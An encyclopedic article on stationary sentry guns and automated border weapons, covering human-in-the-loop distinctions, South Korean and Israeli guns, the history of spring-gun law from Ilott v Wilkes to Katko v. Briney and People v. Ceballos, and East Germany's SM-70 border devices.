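# Stationary Sentry Guns and Automated Border Weapons

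## What a sentry gun is and who decides to fire

A sentry gun is a fixed gun with sensors that detect and track people or vehicles in a set area. A remote operator fires it or, in some designs, the gun fires by itself. The best-known models date from the 2000s. South Korea developed its guns for the Korean Demilitarized Zone (DMZ), the strip about 4 km wide and 250 km long that the 1953 armistice created between the two Koreas. Israel put its guns along the fence around Gaza. Both countries built them for use against people. Related older weapons include the spring gun, a firearm rigged to a tripwire, and the SM-70, an explosive device that East Germany mounted on its border fence.

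All of these weapons are automatic in some sense, but they differ in how much a person still does between someone crossing the line and the gun firing.

### One intrusion, step by step

Suppose a person climbs a fence at night and enters an exclusion zone, an area closed to the public where guards presume that anyone they find is an intruder. A guard or a device first has to detect that something is there. The next step is to identify it, since it could be a deer, a lost farmer, an armed infiltrator, or a soldier from the guard's own side returning from patrol. A warning may follow, usually a shout or a loudspeaker message to stop. A person or a machine then decides whether to fire, and the last step is the shot.

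A tripwire gun skips most of this. A pull on the wire releases the trigger. The device does not distinguish a deer from an infiltrator, and the only warning is whatever sign the owner put up. The person who loaded the gun decided, perhaps weeks earlier, to shoot whoever came that way. Weapons of this kind are called victim-activated because the presence, approach or contact of the person they harm sets them off. Landmines are the most familiar example, and the political scientist Matthew Bolton, in PBS's *5 weapons that don’t need a human to pull the trigger*, calls them a type of "analogue" autonomous weapon.

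At the other extreme is the remote weapon station, a gun mount that a person aims and fires from a distance through cameras and a data link. The operator is in a safer place than a soldier at the gun but does much the same job. They spot a figure on a screen, work out what it is, call out a warning if there is a loudspeaker, and press the trigger. *Robots in Warfare*, an early account of the field, does not classify such a machine as a robot, because a human still makes the decisions.

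A sentry gun's software searches the camera picture for human figures, raises an alarm when it finds one, and follows the figure as it moves. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that South Korea's SGR-A1 and Israel's Sentry Tech reportedly did no more than this on their own. An operator then took control, spoke to the person through the gun's audio equipment, and decided whether to fire based on the person's reaction.

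In autonomous mode, the gun can identify a target and fire without human approval. It compares its sensor readings with a target profile, the pattern of heat, shape or movement that it treats as a target. It can play a warning, and if the figure keeps approaching, it fires according to a programmed rule. The South Korean company DODAAM originally designed its Super aEgis II to operate this way, and added safeguards after prospective buyers worried about mistakes.

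| Step | Tripwire gun | Remote weapon station | Sentry gun with a human trigger | Sentry gun in autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Machine | Person at a screen | Machine | Machine |
| Identification | Nobody | Person | Machine picks out a human figure; person judges who it may be | Machine, by target profile |
| Warning | Nobody, apart from signs | Person | Person, by loudspeaker | Machine, by loudspeaker |
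| Decision | Person who set it, in advance | Person, on the spot | Person, on the spot | Machine, under a rule that a person set in advance |
| Shot | Machine | Machine, on command | Machine, on command | Machine |

The tripwire and the autonomous gun use different technology, but the decision to fire is similar. In both cases, a person has chosen a category of target, "anyone who enters here", and nobody decides whether to fire on the particular person who enters. Unlike the tripwire, the autonomous gun can call out, wait, and hold its fire if the person turns back. People disagree about how much that matters morally.

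### In, on and out of the loop

Boulanin and Verbruggen describe the human role with three now-standard phrases, taken from a 2012 publication by the campaign group Human Rights Watch. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until a person gives the command for that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon can fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and fires at targets with no person supervising in real time.

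The difference between "in the loop" and "on the loop" is clearest when the operator does nothing, perhaps because they have dozed off or are dealing with an alarm from another post. An on-the-loop gun will still fire, but an in-the-loop gun won't.

When a person must pull the trigger, that person decides whether to fire, but may still decide badly. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown that the aircraft was climbing and sending signals on a civilian frequency, but the officers, under stress and already convinced that they faced an attack, mistook it for a descending warplane. The system's data gave them good reason to hold fire.

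Official definitions group these weapons differently, which causes a fair amount of confusion. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the American definition, under which a weapon is autonomous if, after someone activates it, it can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a gun with a human on the loop counts as autonomous. A gun with a human in the loop roughly matches the separate American category of "semi-autonomous" weapons, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026). The directive that contains the definition, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, excludes mines from its scope, although the definition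 might seem to cover landmines if read literally.

That directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard that American diplomats have described as deliberately flexible. It does not require a human in the loop, although officials and commentators often cite it as if it did. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that no such requirement exists. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

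### Automatic watching and automatic firing

A sentry gun can scan a field, pick out a person, lock on and follow them without human help, yet be unable to fire until somebody presses a button. A brochure may fairly call such a gun autonomous because it watches without an operator. Most arguments about particular sentry guns go wrong when readers take the word to mean that the gun can also kill without one.

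*Where to draw the line*, a briefing paper from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, proposes calling weapons "automated" if the machine assists an operator who keeps a meaningful role, and "autonomous" if they select and attack targets without meaningful human control. The distinction is sensible, but manufacturers don't have to follow it. Just Security points out that contractors will often describe a product in whatever terms win the contract.

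A maker can truthfully say that a person fires the gun even when the software has a second setting in which no person does. Just Security cites the Altius, a drone that the American company Anduril marketed as able to carry out an entire mission with an operator "on the loop", meaning supervising it. Its chief executive said in 2023 that, in practice, an operator still had to approve each strike. The drone therefore fits one category based on what it can do and another based on how its users run it.

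Whether a sentry gun has an autonomous mode and whether anyone has switched that mode on are separate questions, and the second is much harder to answer. A gun looks the same in autonomous mode as it does when waiting for a command, and a demonstration video of the turret following a person proves only that it can track. Whether a person makes the decision to fire depends on the software, the settings and the unit's orders, which outsiders rarely see.

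### What the sensors measure

The three guns in SIPRI's study all combined ordinary digital cameras with infrared cameras, which register heat. Their software recognised people chiefly by patterns of heat and motion. The underlying technique, automatic target recognition, dates from the 1970s and is simple in principle. The program compares a signature from the sensors with templates in its memory and looks for a match. Other weapons used the technique to find large military objects, such as tanks, which the software could often recognise by shape and height. Sentry guns were the only type of weapon that used it to find people.

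DODAAM advertised that the Super aEgis II could detect a human-sized target at 3 km by day and 2.2 km at night, but at that distance the gun could identify the target only as human. Boulanin and Verbruggen described the recognition as "very crude", with no ability to tell a civilian from a soldier. They also found that false detections from target-recognition software rose significantly in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds, which is a problem for a gun that stands outdoors all year. Reported refinements, such as recognizing raised arms as a sign of surrender, each added one more pattern to detect but did not enable the gun to distinguish civilians from soldiers.

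In 2017 the best computer vision could label simple actions such as walking, running and waving, but it could not determine a person's intent, such as why they were running. Software has improved a great deal since then, and current models can describe clothing, posture and the object in someone's hand, which allows better guesses. But a camera still can't measure civilian status, because status depends on who a person is and what part, if any, they take in the fighting. For example, a farmer looking for a goat and a scout dressed as a farmer can give off the same heat and walk at the same pace.

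Identifying a target is far easier for guns that intercept missiles than for sentry guns. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects warships, checks whether an object is coming closer, whether its path will end at the ship, and whether its speed falls within a set range. Radar can measure these things well, and little besides an attack meets all three conditions. Navies let such guns fire with a human on the loop because there is very little time to respond to a missile. A person first seen on foot 3 km away would need more than half an hour to walk to a sentry gun. The American Department of Defense's 2012 rules allowed supervised weapons to intercept sudden attacks on manned bases and vehicles "with the exception of selecting humans as targets".

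### Why armies wanted them, and how few they built

In June 1984, a Colorado company called Robot Defense Systems finished a prototype of an armed robot guard, the PROWLER (Programmable Robot Observer With Logical Enemy Response). It looked like a miniature tank and carried two machine guns and a grenade launcher. Unlike a fixed sentry gun, it was mobile, but it did not yet have the sensors and software to patrol a perimeter and identify intruders. Rogers (1984) reported in *Birth of the Killer Robots* that buyers would be able to choose whether it needed permission from a remote monitoring station before it opened fire. The company's marketing coordinator said that any armed version in the United States would always have a human in the loop, but added that some other countries did not have the same political or moral considerations.

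The company's president suggested using the robots to guard pipelines, air bases and palaces "when you're outnumbered". A security specialist at Bechtel, a construction firm that had proposed the robots for a site in the Middle East, said a round-the-clock guard could cost as much as $300,000 a year at highly trained military postings, against perhaps $200,000 for the machine. He said the machine would not get bored, feel lonesome or fall asleep, but he doubted that security robots were fit to carry lethal weapons yet. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, could not imagine anyone letting "an armed thing as stupid as a robot" near people. The PROWLER never got past the experimental stage, and its maker went out of business.

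An army that posted two soldiers every 500 metres along a line as long as the Korean DMZ would need a thousand of them awake at any hour, and several times that number on the roster. Nearly all of them would be watching ground where nothing was happening, and attention fades on that kind of duty. South Korea also relies on conscripts, and has fewer of them each year because of its very low birth rate. It is hard to say how much these staffing problems influenced the planners. Boulanin and Verbruggen give border security as the reason both South Korea and Israel began their programmes, and mention savings in manpower only as a general attraction of military autonomy.

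SIPRI's 2017 dataset covered 381 military systems with some autonomous function, and only three were anti-personnel sentry guns: the SGR-A1 (completed in 2006 and retired by 2017), the Sentry Tech (2007) and the Super aEgis II (2010). Only Israel and South Korea produced them. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly bought the Super aEgis II to protect air bases and other important sites. By comparison, at least 89 countries owned automatic air defence systems.

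Boulanin and Verbruggen thought that the guns, as their owners then used them, might be more accurately described as "weaponized autonomous surveillance systems". The guns kept watch autonomously, but once one had detected a person, it handed control to people in a command centre. Boulanin and Verbruggen drew on open sources, including interviews, defence publications, press releases and YouTube videos, and graded their data for reliability because much of it was hard to verify. The Super aEgis II was the only one of the three models with a known autonomous mode, and the evidence that every customer kept a human in the loop was a statement by the company that sold it.

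## Spring guns and the courts

In the early nineteenth century, English landowners set spring guns in their woods and gardens to shoot poachers and thieves. Nobody stood at these guns, so when one wounded a person, judges had to decide whether the absent owner had done anything wrong. A sentry gun in autonomous mode raises the same difficulty.

### England, 1820 to 1861

The landowner won the first important case, *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820). A man entered a wood where he knew the owner had set spring guns, accidentally stepped on a wire, and set one off. The Court of King's Bench rejected his claim for his injuries because he had known of the danger. Holroyd, one of the judges, reasoned that a trespasser who has notice of the guns fires the shot himself. As Bohlen and Burns (1926) point out in *The Privilege to Protect Property by Dangerous Barriers and Mechanical Devices*, the court also conceded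 that an owner who sees a trespasser gains no right to shoot him by announcing that he will. A warning therefore fully protected a landowner whose spring gun shot a trespasser, but not one who fired the gun himself.

The decision caused a public outcry. Sydney Smith, a clergyman who had helped to found the *Edinburgh Review*, attacked spring guns in two essays there, arguing that a landowner had no more right to shoot a trespasser with a machine than with his own hand. In 1827 Parliament overrode the judges by making it a misdemeanour to set a spring gun, mantrap or similar engine with intent to kill or grievously injure a trespasser or anyone else who came into contact with it. The only exception was a device set inside a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise to protect the house. (Bohlen and Burns write at one point that the exception also required notice, but their summary of the clause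 mentions only the place and the hours.) The Act did not cover devices that merely frightened people. In 1857 a man who had been knocked down and slightly hurt by a loud explosion lost his case because he had no evidence that the device could cause grievous harm.

The next well-known case, *Bird v Holbrook*, was decided in 1828, but the shooting happened in 1825, before the Act. Holbrook had a walled tulip garden a mile from his home. After thieves took flowers and roots from it, he set a spring gun and put up no sign. Bird, the victim, had gone into the garden after an escaped peafowl. Quimbee's *Bird v. Holbrook*, a case brief for law students, gives his age as nineteen.

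The plaintiff won in *Bird v Holbrook*, but the judges gave different reasons. Chief Justice Best, who had also sat in *Ilott*, thought the lack of notice mattered most. He reasoned that an owner who wanted to deter people would tell them about the gun, so one who kept quiet must want to hurt them. Burrough reasoned more broadly that Holbrook could not lawfully have taken Bird into custody if he had been there, and that "no man can do indirectly that which he is forbidden to do directly". A sign at the gate might have saved Holbrook from liability on Best's reasoning, but it would have made no difference on Burrough's.

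Parliament later repealed the 1827 Act but re-enacted its substance in section 31 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, including the exception for spring guns set in a house at night.

### The empty farmhouse in Iowa

American judges never accepted *Ilott* in full. Connecticut's highest court rejected it in 1840, saying it came from the same spirit as England's game laws. Bohlen and Burns found that by 1926 American courts unanimously agreed that an owner may not set a deadly device to stop mere trespass.

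Law students now read *Katko v. Briney*, a spring-gun case that the Supreme Court of Iowa decided in 1971. CALI's *Defenses Against the Intentional Torts*, a casebook chapter, reprints much of the opinion. Bertha Briney had inherited a farmhouse in which no one had lived for years. Over about ten years of break-ins, she and her husband Edward boarded the windows and posted "no trespass" signs. In June 1967 they left a loaded shotgun in a bedroom, set to fire when someone opened the door. Edward first aimed it at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about the gun.

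Five weeks later Marvin Katko, a petrol station attendant, broke in with a friend to look for old bottles and fruit jars. He had taken some from the house before. The shot destroyed much of his lower right leg, and he spent 40 days in hospital. He pleaded guilty to minor larceny, paid a $50 fine, and sued the Brineys.

The trial judge told the jury that an owner may use reasonable force to protect property, but not force that will kill or inflict great bodily injury, even on a trespasser who is breaking the law. An owner could use a spring gun only against someone committing a felony of violence or a felony punishable by death, or someone endangering human life. The judge added that breaking and entering is not a felony of violence. These instructions left the Brineys very little to argue, but Katko still had to prove that they had set the gun in a vacant house to protect household goods,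 that they had used more force than was reasonably necessary, and that the gun had caused his injuries.

The jurors, all from the Brineys' community, awarded Katko $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, half of the $60,000 he had asked for, according to Time. His medical bills and lost wages came to about $3,600, so most of the compensation must have been for the pain and for a leg that stayed deformed and shorter than the other.

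The Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the verdict. It relied on the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, which puts life and limb above an owner's interest in keeping people out. Under the *Restatement*, an owner who could not lawfully shoot an intruder in person cannot do so with a mechanical device.

Justice Larson dissented. He thought the jury should have decided whether the Brineys meant to shoot anyone, since both had testified that they only wanted to scare intruders. That testimony is hard to reconcile with a loaded gun aimed at the legs of whoever opened the door. Larson had a stronger argument against the punitive damages. He thought it intolerable for a burglar to profit from his own crime, and argued that compensation alone would deter other owners. The majority did not rule on this because the Brineys had not raised it at trial.

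The Brineys had to sell 80 of their 120 acres to pay the judgment. Many people were outraged on their behalf, and legislators in several states introduced "Briney Bills" to widen the right of self-defence. Some failed, and a court struck down at least one as unconstitutional. Iowa ended up with a stricter rule than the one applied to the Brineys. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2026) makes it an aggravated misdemeanour to set a spring gun "in any place" if the gun is meant to be triggered by a person and can seriously injure them. The offence is complete once the gun is set, even if nobody comes near it.

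### The argument by premises

The reasoning that runs through these cases looks like this:

1. An owner may use through a device only the force that he could lawfully use if he were present.
2. Deadly force is lawful against some intruders and not others, and a device cannot judge which kind it faces.
3. So an owner may not set a deadly device.

In *Katko*, the limit on the force an owner may use was enough on its own to make the Brineys liable. If Edward Briney had been sitting in the bedroom and had known that two men had come for fruit jars, he could not lawfully have shot them. The gun's inability to judge did not affect the outcome, because it hit the sort of person the Brineys had set it for.

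Bohlen and Burns thought it "more than doubtful", though, that the common law forbids people to do indirectly whatever they may not do directly. An owner who finds a harmless stranger climbing his fence, for example, may not jab the stranger's hands with a spike, but he may string barbed wire that does the same. They knew of no English or American case that made an owner liable to a trespasser for such wire. The wire does little harm, trespassers usually see or expect it, and no owner can patrol a long boundary in person. Bohlen and Burns distinguished deadly devices because they held that the interest in life and limb differs in kind from the interest in property, so no saving in watchmen's wages could justify the excess force.

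The fact that a device cannot judge also does not prove that an owner may not set one. A gun that fires at everyone will sometimes hit someone the owner could lawfully have shot, and American courts mostly excused the owner when that happened. In Alabama in 1909, a burglar shot by a spring gun while breaking into a store recovered nothing. Texas allowed killing to prevent theft at night, and a court there held that a grower who guarded his melon patch with spring guns took the risk that the person who set one off was not a thief.

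The law gave an owner less protection when a spring gun shot someone by mistake than when a person did. A householder who shoots someone he reasonably but wrongly takes for a murderous burglar has a defence, and so does an owner whose watchman makes the same mistake. In *State v. Green* (1921), a South Carolina court refused that defence to a man whose spring gun had killed a trespasser, even though the circumstances might have deceived him too had he been there. A person who pleads self-defence must have actually believed he was in danger, a requirement Bohlen and Burns saw as "a very real protection" for innocent people. Someone on the spot may still realise that the figure at the door is only a neighbour, however suspicious things look.

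### Ceballos and the lucky owner

Don Ceballos lived alone above his garage in San Anselmo, California. In May 1970, after a theft and later signs that someone had tried to force the lock, he set a pistol to fire when the garage door opened. Two days later, two boys aged 16 and 15 came to the house while he was out. Neither had a gun or a knife. The older boy, Stephen, removed the lock with a crowbar. When he pulled at the door, the pistol fired and hit him in the face. A jury convicted Ceballos of assault with a deadly weapon, and he received probation.

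On appeal he reversed the "as if present" argument. He argued that if an owner may do by device only what he could do in person, then he may also do by device anything he could do in person, including shooting a burglar. He had a precedent in *United States v. Gilliam*, an 1882 case in which a court excused a man whose spring gun killed a thief breaking into his goose house at night.

The California Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction for two reasons. The narrower one, which Burke (1974) explained for the court in *People v. Ceballos*, was that Ceballos could not lawfully have shot Stephen in person either. California's definition of burglary had become so broad that it covered entering a store to shoplift, which would not justify a store detective in killing the shoplifter. Deadly force was justified only against a crime that threatened death or serious injury, and this burglary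 did not, because nobody was in the house except the boys.

Burke also gave a broader reason, declining to apply the "were he present" exception in criminal cases at all. He quoted an objection from a draft comment to the Model Penal Code, the American Law Institute's template for state criminal law, that under the exception "liability depends upon fortuitous results". People are supposed to be able to know beforehand what the criminal law allows, but an owner who sets a spring gun cannot know whether it will shoot a murderer or a policeman checking the lock. In 1923 Virginia's highest court upheld the murder conviction of a shopkeeper whose spring gun had killed a policeman trying the shop door, though the same act might have been no crime if the gun had killed an armed robber instead.

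Luck does affect guilt elsewhere in criminal law. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian commits a worse crime than one who gets home safely, but both have committed an offence, whereas the old exception let the lucky owner off altogether. Burke's rule removes that oddity. An owner still may not do by machine what he could not lawfully do in person, but his right to use force in person does not entitle him to use it by machine.

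It is less clear how firmly California settled the point. The house was empty, so the court did not have to rule on a gun that shot an armed attacker while a family slept upstairs. Burke ended his discussion of the exception by saying only that it did not apply in the circumstances of the case.

There are some arguments for letting residents set spring guns. *Spring Guns*, a section of a legal treatise, reports the advocates' view that if the law lets a resident use deadly force, it should not matter whether the resident does so personally or through the gun as an "agent". The gun also stops an intruder before any confrontation, which might matter to someone elderly or infirm. Bohlen and Burns had some sympathy for residents. They suggested treating an innocent victim of a gun set at night in an occupied home like a bystander accidentally hit by a shot fired in self-defence, although they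 admitted that no court had taken this view. The comparison is weak because, unlike a sleeping resident, a person firing in self-defence has already met an attacker.

Under the final Model Penal Code, whether an owner may use a device to protect property depends on the device, not on who the intruder turns out to be. The device must not be designed to cause death or serious injury, and the owner must not know that it creates a substantial risk of either. Using it must also be reasonable in the circumstances as he believes them to be. Finally, the device must be of a kind customarily used for that purpose, or the owner must take reasonable care to warn likely intruders. These rules permit a barbed-wire fence but not a spring gun.

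### Posner's objection to flat rules

While *Katko* was on appeal, the legal scholar Richard Posner argued in *Killing or Wounding to Protect a Property Interest* (1971) that both sides had the question wrong. He asked which rule would minimize the total cost of thefts, injuries and precautions. He read *Bird v Holbrook* as a clash between two useful activities, growing tulips and keeping peafowl. If gardeners may set hidden guns freely, people who keep birds will be afraid to chase them, but if guns are banned and there are few police, growing valuable tulips may not be worth the trouble.

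He concluded that neither a blanket ban nor blanket permission was likely to be best, and proposed a test of reasonableness. A court would weigh the value of the property, how hard it was to protect in other ways, how likely innocent people were to wander in, what warning the owner gave, and how deadly the device was. The Brineys would do badly on several counts because their goods were worth little, they could have stored them elsewhere, and they gave no warning of the gun.

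Posner's approach explains the barbed-wire cases better than Burrough's maxim does. Its weakness, the one that troubled Burke, is that an owner learns whether the gun was reasonable only after it has shot someone and a court has weighed the competing interests. It also assigns injuries a monetary value and weighs that against the value of tulips, a comparison Bohlen and Burns had ruled out from the start.

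### What a notice changes

A sign keeps some people away, and it can stand in for the spoken warning that an owner must usually give before using force. It is also evidence, as Best thought, that the owner wanted to deter people and not to wound them. For barbed wire and broken glass, that may be enough to protect the owner from liability.

None of this gives an owner the right to shoot. Under the *Restatement*, an owner cannot gain a privilege to inflict deadly harm by giving notice that he intends to, so a sign on the Brineys' door would not have excused them. The opposing argument, that a trespasser who reads the sign has accepted the risk, confuses taking a risk with consenting to the harm. Someone who walks through a bad neighbourhood at night after hearing about muggings has not agreed to be mugged. Bohlen and Burns made much the same point about the man in *Ilott*, who hoped to avoid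 the wires and never consented to being hit. Signs also do not warn small children, people who cannot read them, or anyone who arrives in the dark.

### Would a better sensor satisfy the courts?

In *The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots*, Meyerowitz (2019) draws on *Katko* to ask whether an owner could use a security robot to injure or kill thieves. His example is a patrol robot whose makers advertised "smart object detection". In a demonstration video, a man peering through windows runs away when two of the robots approach, and a drone follows him.

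Some of the courts' objections to spring guns would be much weaker against a gun that could reliably tell a child from a burglar. Bohlen and Burns objected that a spring gun cannot distinguish a lawful visitor from an intruder, choose a suitable degree of force, or call out a warning. Software might keep a gun from firing at a firefighter in uniform, and a gun fitted with a loudspeaker can give a warning and allow time for an answer.

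But the sensor would not have helped Ceballos, since Stephen was both a child and, according to the defence, a burglar. Burglary depends on what a person intends to do inside, which a camera cannot see, and Stephen testified that he had not been sure he would steal anything. Even if a sensor could detect intent, the law would still not allow an owner to kill a thief in an empty building. Better recognition makes a gun less likely to shoot the wrong person, but in both *Katko* and *Ceballos* the gun shot the kind of person its owner meant it to shoot.

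The harder case is an occupied house with an armed attacker at the door. A good sensor would at least partly answer the objection about luck, since the owner would no longer rely on luck alone to ensure that the person shot was an attacker. But it would not supply the belief that self-defence law requires. Burke wrote that deadly devices are "without mercy or discretion", and that there is always a chance that a person who is present will realise deadly force is unnecessary. A court could decide that a sufficiently accurate machine makes up for losing that chance, but it would have to change the rule. Iowa's statute and the Model Penal Code leave even less room, because they depend on the harm a device can do to a person, not on how accurately it selects a target.

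Unlike someone who sets a spring gun, an owner who watches through a camera and fires by remote control can see who is at the door, speak to them, and decide not to fire. A court could therefore judge him much as it would if he were standing there. These rules apply to private owners, while an army or police force at a border must follow other rules, including treaties on mines and booby-traps and standards for the use of lethal force.

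## The SM-70 on the East German border

Between 1970 and 1984 East Germany, officially the German Democratic Republic (GDR), used tripwire weapons on a far larger scale than any English landowner had. It mounted explosive devices called SM-70s on its border fence with West Germany, to be set off by escaping citizens. The SM-70 was a fixed, unattended weapon, though it was not a gun and its only sensor was a wire. German courts later had to decide who was responsible for the deaths.

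### A weapon pointed along the fence

About two and a half million people fled the GDR for the West between 1949 and the summer of 1961. The government closed the border in Berlin that August and began mining its border with West Germany in the autumn, at first with buried mines. Border troops put up the first few SM-70s in 1970 and installed them systematically from early 1972, according to BGH (2005), a judgment of Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

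SM-70 stood for "directional fragmentation mine 70". Each device sat on the eastern side of a metal mesh fence, next to taut wires. When someone disturbed a wire, a charge fired about 90 sharp-edged pieces of metal along the fence in a widening cone, with enough force to maim or kill. The archive of the Stasi, the East German secret police, explains in *Information zum Diebstahl von 2 Schützenminen vom Typ SM 70* (Stasi-Mediathek) that the troops mounted the devices to fire over East German ground.

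The SM-70 worked much like a spring gun, except that officers could switch it off when their own men had to work near the fence, so a person decided when a stretch of fence was live.

By the usual estimates, tens of thousands of SM-70s hung on the fence at their peak, along more than 400 km of a border nearly 1,400 km long. The total made must have been higher, since the troops had to replace every device that went off. Ground mines were far more numerous. East German engineers laid more than a million of them along about 800 km between 1961 and 1983, according to *Verwundet geborgen*, a study of wounded fugitives (Schmole 2015). One state factory near Dessau, the Chemiewerk Kapen, made all the explosive devices for the western border.

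The Berlin Wall had no SM-70s, although people often picture them there. Guards with rifles did the shooting at the Wall. *Border regime*, a page by Berlin's Senate Chancellery, confirms that the city's border had neither mines nor self-firing devices.

### What the leaders knew

In December 1971 the leadership of the defence ministry met to discuss installing more SM-70s. BGH (1994), the appeal judgment against three members of the National Defence Council, describes the paper presented at the meeting. According to the paper, the fragments would reliably stop anyone who tried to get through, and 75% of the game animals hit in trials had suffered fatal injuries. When the minister mentioned how deadly the device was, Heinz Kessler, the army's chief of staff, asked whether it could fire hard rubber balls instead. Erich Honecker, who led the ruling party and chaired the council, decided to keep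 the metal fragments.

Kessler's question shows that the people in charge had thought of a less deadly version. The council approved the planned use in July 1972, with Kessler present, and voted in 1974, 1976 and 1977 to extend the system. According to a report to the 1977 meeting, the SM-70 was the most effective part of the barrier.

### Counting the dead and injured

SM-70s caused four of the seven deaths considered in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001). Hans-Friedrich Franck reached West Germany in January 1973 but died of his wounds there. Wolfgang Vogler, aged 25, set off three devices in July 1974. Guards dragged him away by the legs 20 minutes later and loaded him onto a lorry, which stood for about another 20 minutes. He reached a hospital nearly two hours after the explosion and died the next day. Wolfgang Bothe was wounded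 by an explosion in April 1980 and died a month later. Frank Mater, aged 20, died near the fence in March 1984.

Berlin prosecutors counted 33 people killed by mines along the whole border. *Die Todesopfer an Mauer und Grenze* (Hertle and Sälter 2006) reproduces this figure, which combines deaths from ground mines and SM-70s. It is therefore an upper limit on the SM-70 deaths that the prosecutors could prove. They also counted 253 people injured by mines of both kinds: 152 civilians, mostly fugitives, and 101 border soldiers, whom the mines could not distinguish from fugitives.

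Much larger totals also circulate, but they measure different things. The same prosecutors counted 270 deaths from all proven violence at the border, most of them shootings. A police unit that included suspected cases counted 421. The Arbeitsgemeinschaft 13. August, the private association that runs the Checkpoint Charlie museum in Berlin, had counted 1,135 by 2005 because it included every death it could connect with escape or the border, including accidents. Totals also depend on the area covered. *Bei Fluchtversuchen starben in der Ostsee und an den Grenzen von Ostblockstaaten* (2023), by the Forschungskonsortium "Eiserner Vorhang", counts 212 East Germans who died while escaping across the Baltic or the borders of other Eastern bloc countries, far from any SM-70.

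East German secrecy made SM-70 casualties harder to count. Officials did not tell hospital doctors how patients had been wounded, and death certificates left out the cause of death. Western observers who heard an explosion and saw guards carry someone away often could not tell who it was or whether the person had survived.

The number of injured fugitives is even less certain. Experts usually put it at about 1,000 for all weapons, without explaining how they reached that figure. Schmole suggests at least 6,000, based on estimates of the dead and a ratio of roughly six injured for each death. That ratio is weak evidence for the effects of the SM-70 because it comes partly from West German records of incidents around West Berlin in the late 1960s, where and when there were no SM-70s. The prosecutors' figures for mines show between four and five injured civilians for each death.

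One survivor, Holger Weck, told a court that he lay for an hour and a half with life-threatening wounds from the devices before anyone took him to hospital. When his scars later did not heal, doctors at the Stasi's prison hospital mocked him.

### Michael Gartenschläger takes two

The GDR denied that the devices existed, and Michael Gartenschläger wanted to prove that they did. An East German court had sentenced him to life imprisonment at 17 for sabotage and agitation against the state. He served almost ten years before West Germany bought his release in 1971.

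On the night of 27 March 1976 he and some helpers set off an SM-70 from a safe distance as a test, and neither side noticed. A few days later he came back and took one off the fence. The Stasi archive dates this to 30 March, while the BGH puts it in the night before 1 April. He took a second device in the night before 23 April, according to the court, or on 24 April, according to Chronik der Mauer, an online history of the Wall. He showed his finds to West German authorities, two magazines and the Arbeitsgemeinschaft 13. August.

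West Germans already had good reason to disbelieve the denials. People in northern Bavaria had watched troops install wire-triggered mines in 1971, and Franck had died in a western hospital. Hardly anyone in the West had known how the device was built or exactly what it did, but now there were two to examine. The GDR had signed a treaty on relations with West Germany in 1972 and attended the Helsinki conference on European security in 1975, and it badly wanted international respect. The BGH wrote that the removals had exposed the GDR before the whole world and caught it in a lie.

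The Stasi at first treated the removal as a theft. It listed the missing parts and required the factory to quickly carry out measures against further removals, according to Stasi-Mediathek's *Aktennotiz von einem besonderen Vorkommnis an der Staatsgrenze*. After *Der Spiegel* published an article in mid-April, the Stasi also knew who had taken the first device. Its minister, Erich Mielke, ordered his men to arrest Gartenschläger if he returned and to kill him if they could not arrest him.

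Gartenschläger returned on the evening of 30 April with two armed helpers. Four men from a Stasi special company lay in the grass on the western side of the fence, which stood 30 metres inside East German territory. The Stasi had switched off the nearby SM-70s to protect its men. Gartenschläger's party noticed new floodlights and grew uneasy, and he decided to set off a device instead of taking one. He was within ten metres of the fence, pistol in hand, when one of the hidden men reached for his gun and knocked it against something. The trial court could not rule out that Gartenschläger fired first. All four men fired on automatic and killed him. Sources date his death to either 30 April or 1 May. The Stasi had his body examined anonymously and gave the gunmen a medal that they were not allowed to wear.

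His evidence made the official denial hard to believe, but it did not get the devices taken down. The council voted to extend the system that November, less than seven months after his death.

### Why the devices came down

The debate that led to the removal of the SM-70s took place at the council's meeting of 1 July 1983. The defence minister proposed moving them in stages from the front fence to positions further inland, not scrapping them. He said the fence stood only 30 to 50 metres from the border, which made the devices easy to attack from the West. Some people who set them off still got across, wounded or unhurt, and the West could watch and document the recovery of the injured and the dead.

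Honecker went further and said the GDR should aim for a border that needed no mines. He spoke of averting political damage and giving opponents less material for propaganda. The council approved the minister's plan subject to remarks like these. The troops then rebuilt the barriers to work without mines or self-firing devices. The SM-70s were gone by the end of 1984, and according to the BGH, the troops had cleared both kinds of weapon by 1 July 1985.

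Many West Germans thought they had paid for the removal. In the days before the meeting, the West German government agreed to guarantee a bank loan of a billion marks to the GDR, which Franz Josef Strauss, the conservative premier of Bavaria, had helped to arrange. The timing is consistent with a bargain, and a government short of western money had an obvious reason to care about political damage. The minister's proposal to move the devices out of sight is harder to reconcile with one, since a lender who wanted them gone would hardly have settled for that. Neither the minister nor Honecker mentioned the loan in the passages the BGH quoted. The loan may well have pushed Honecker towards removing the devices altogether, but those passages don't prove a bargain.

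Treaty pressure is a weaker explanation. The GDR had joined the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocol restricting mines and booby-traps was due to take effect in December 1983. But the protocol applied to armed conflict, not to a government policing its own citizens in peacetime. In 1974 the GDR had also ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which protects life and the freedom to leave one's country, but it kept adding SM-70s. The new protocol probably mattered mostly because it added to the GDR's embarrassment.

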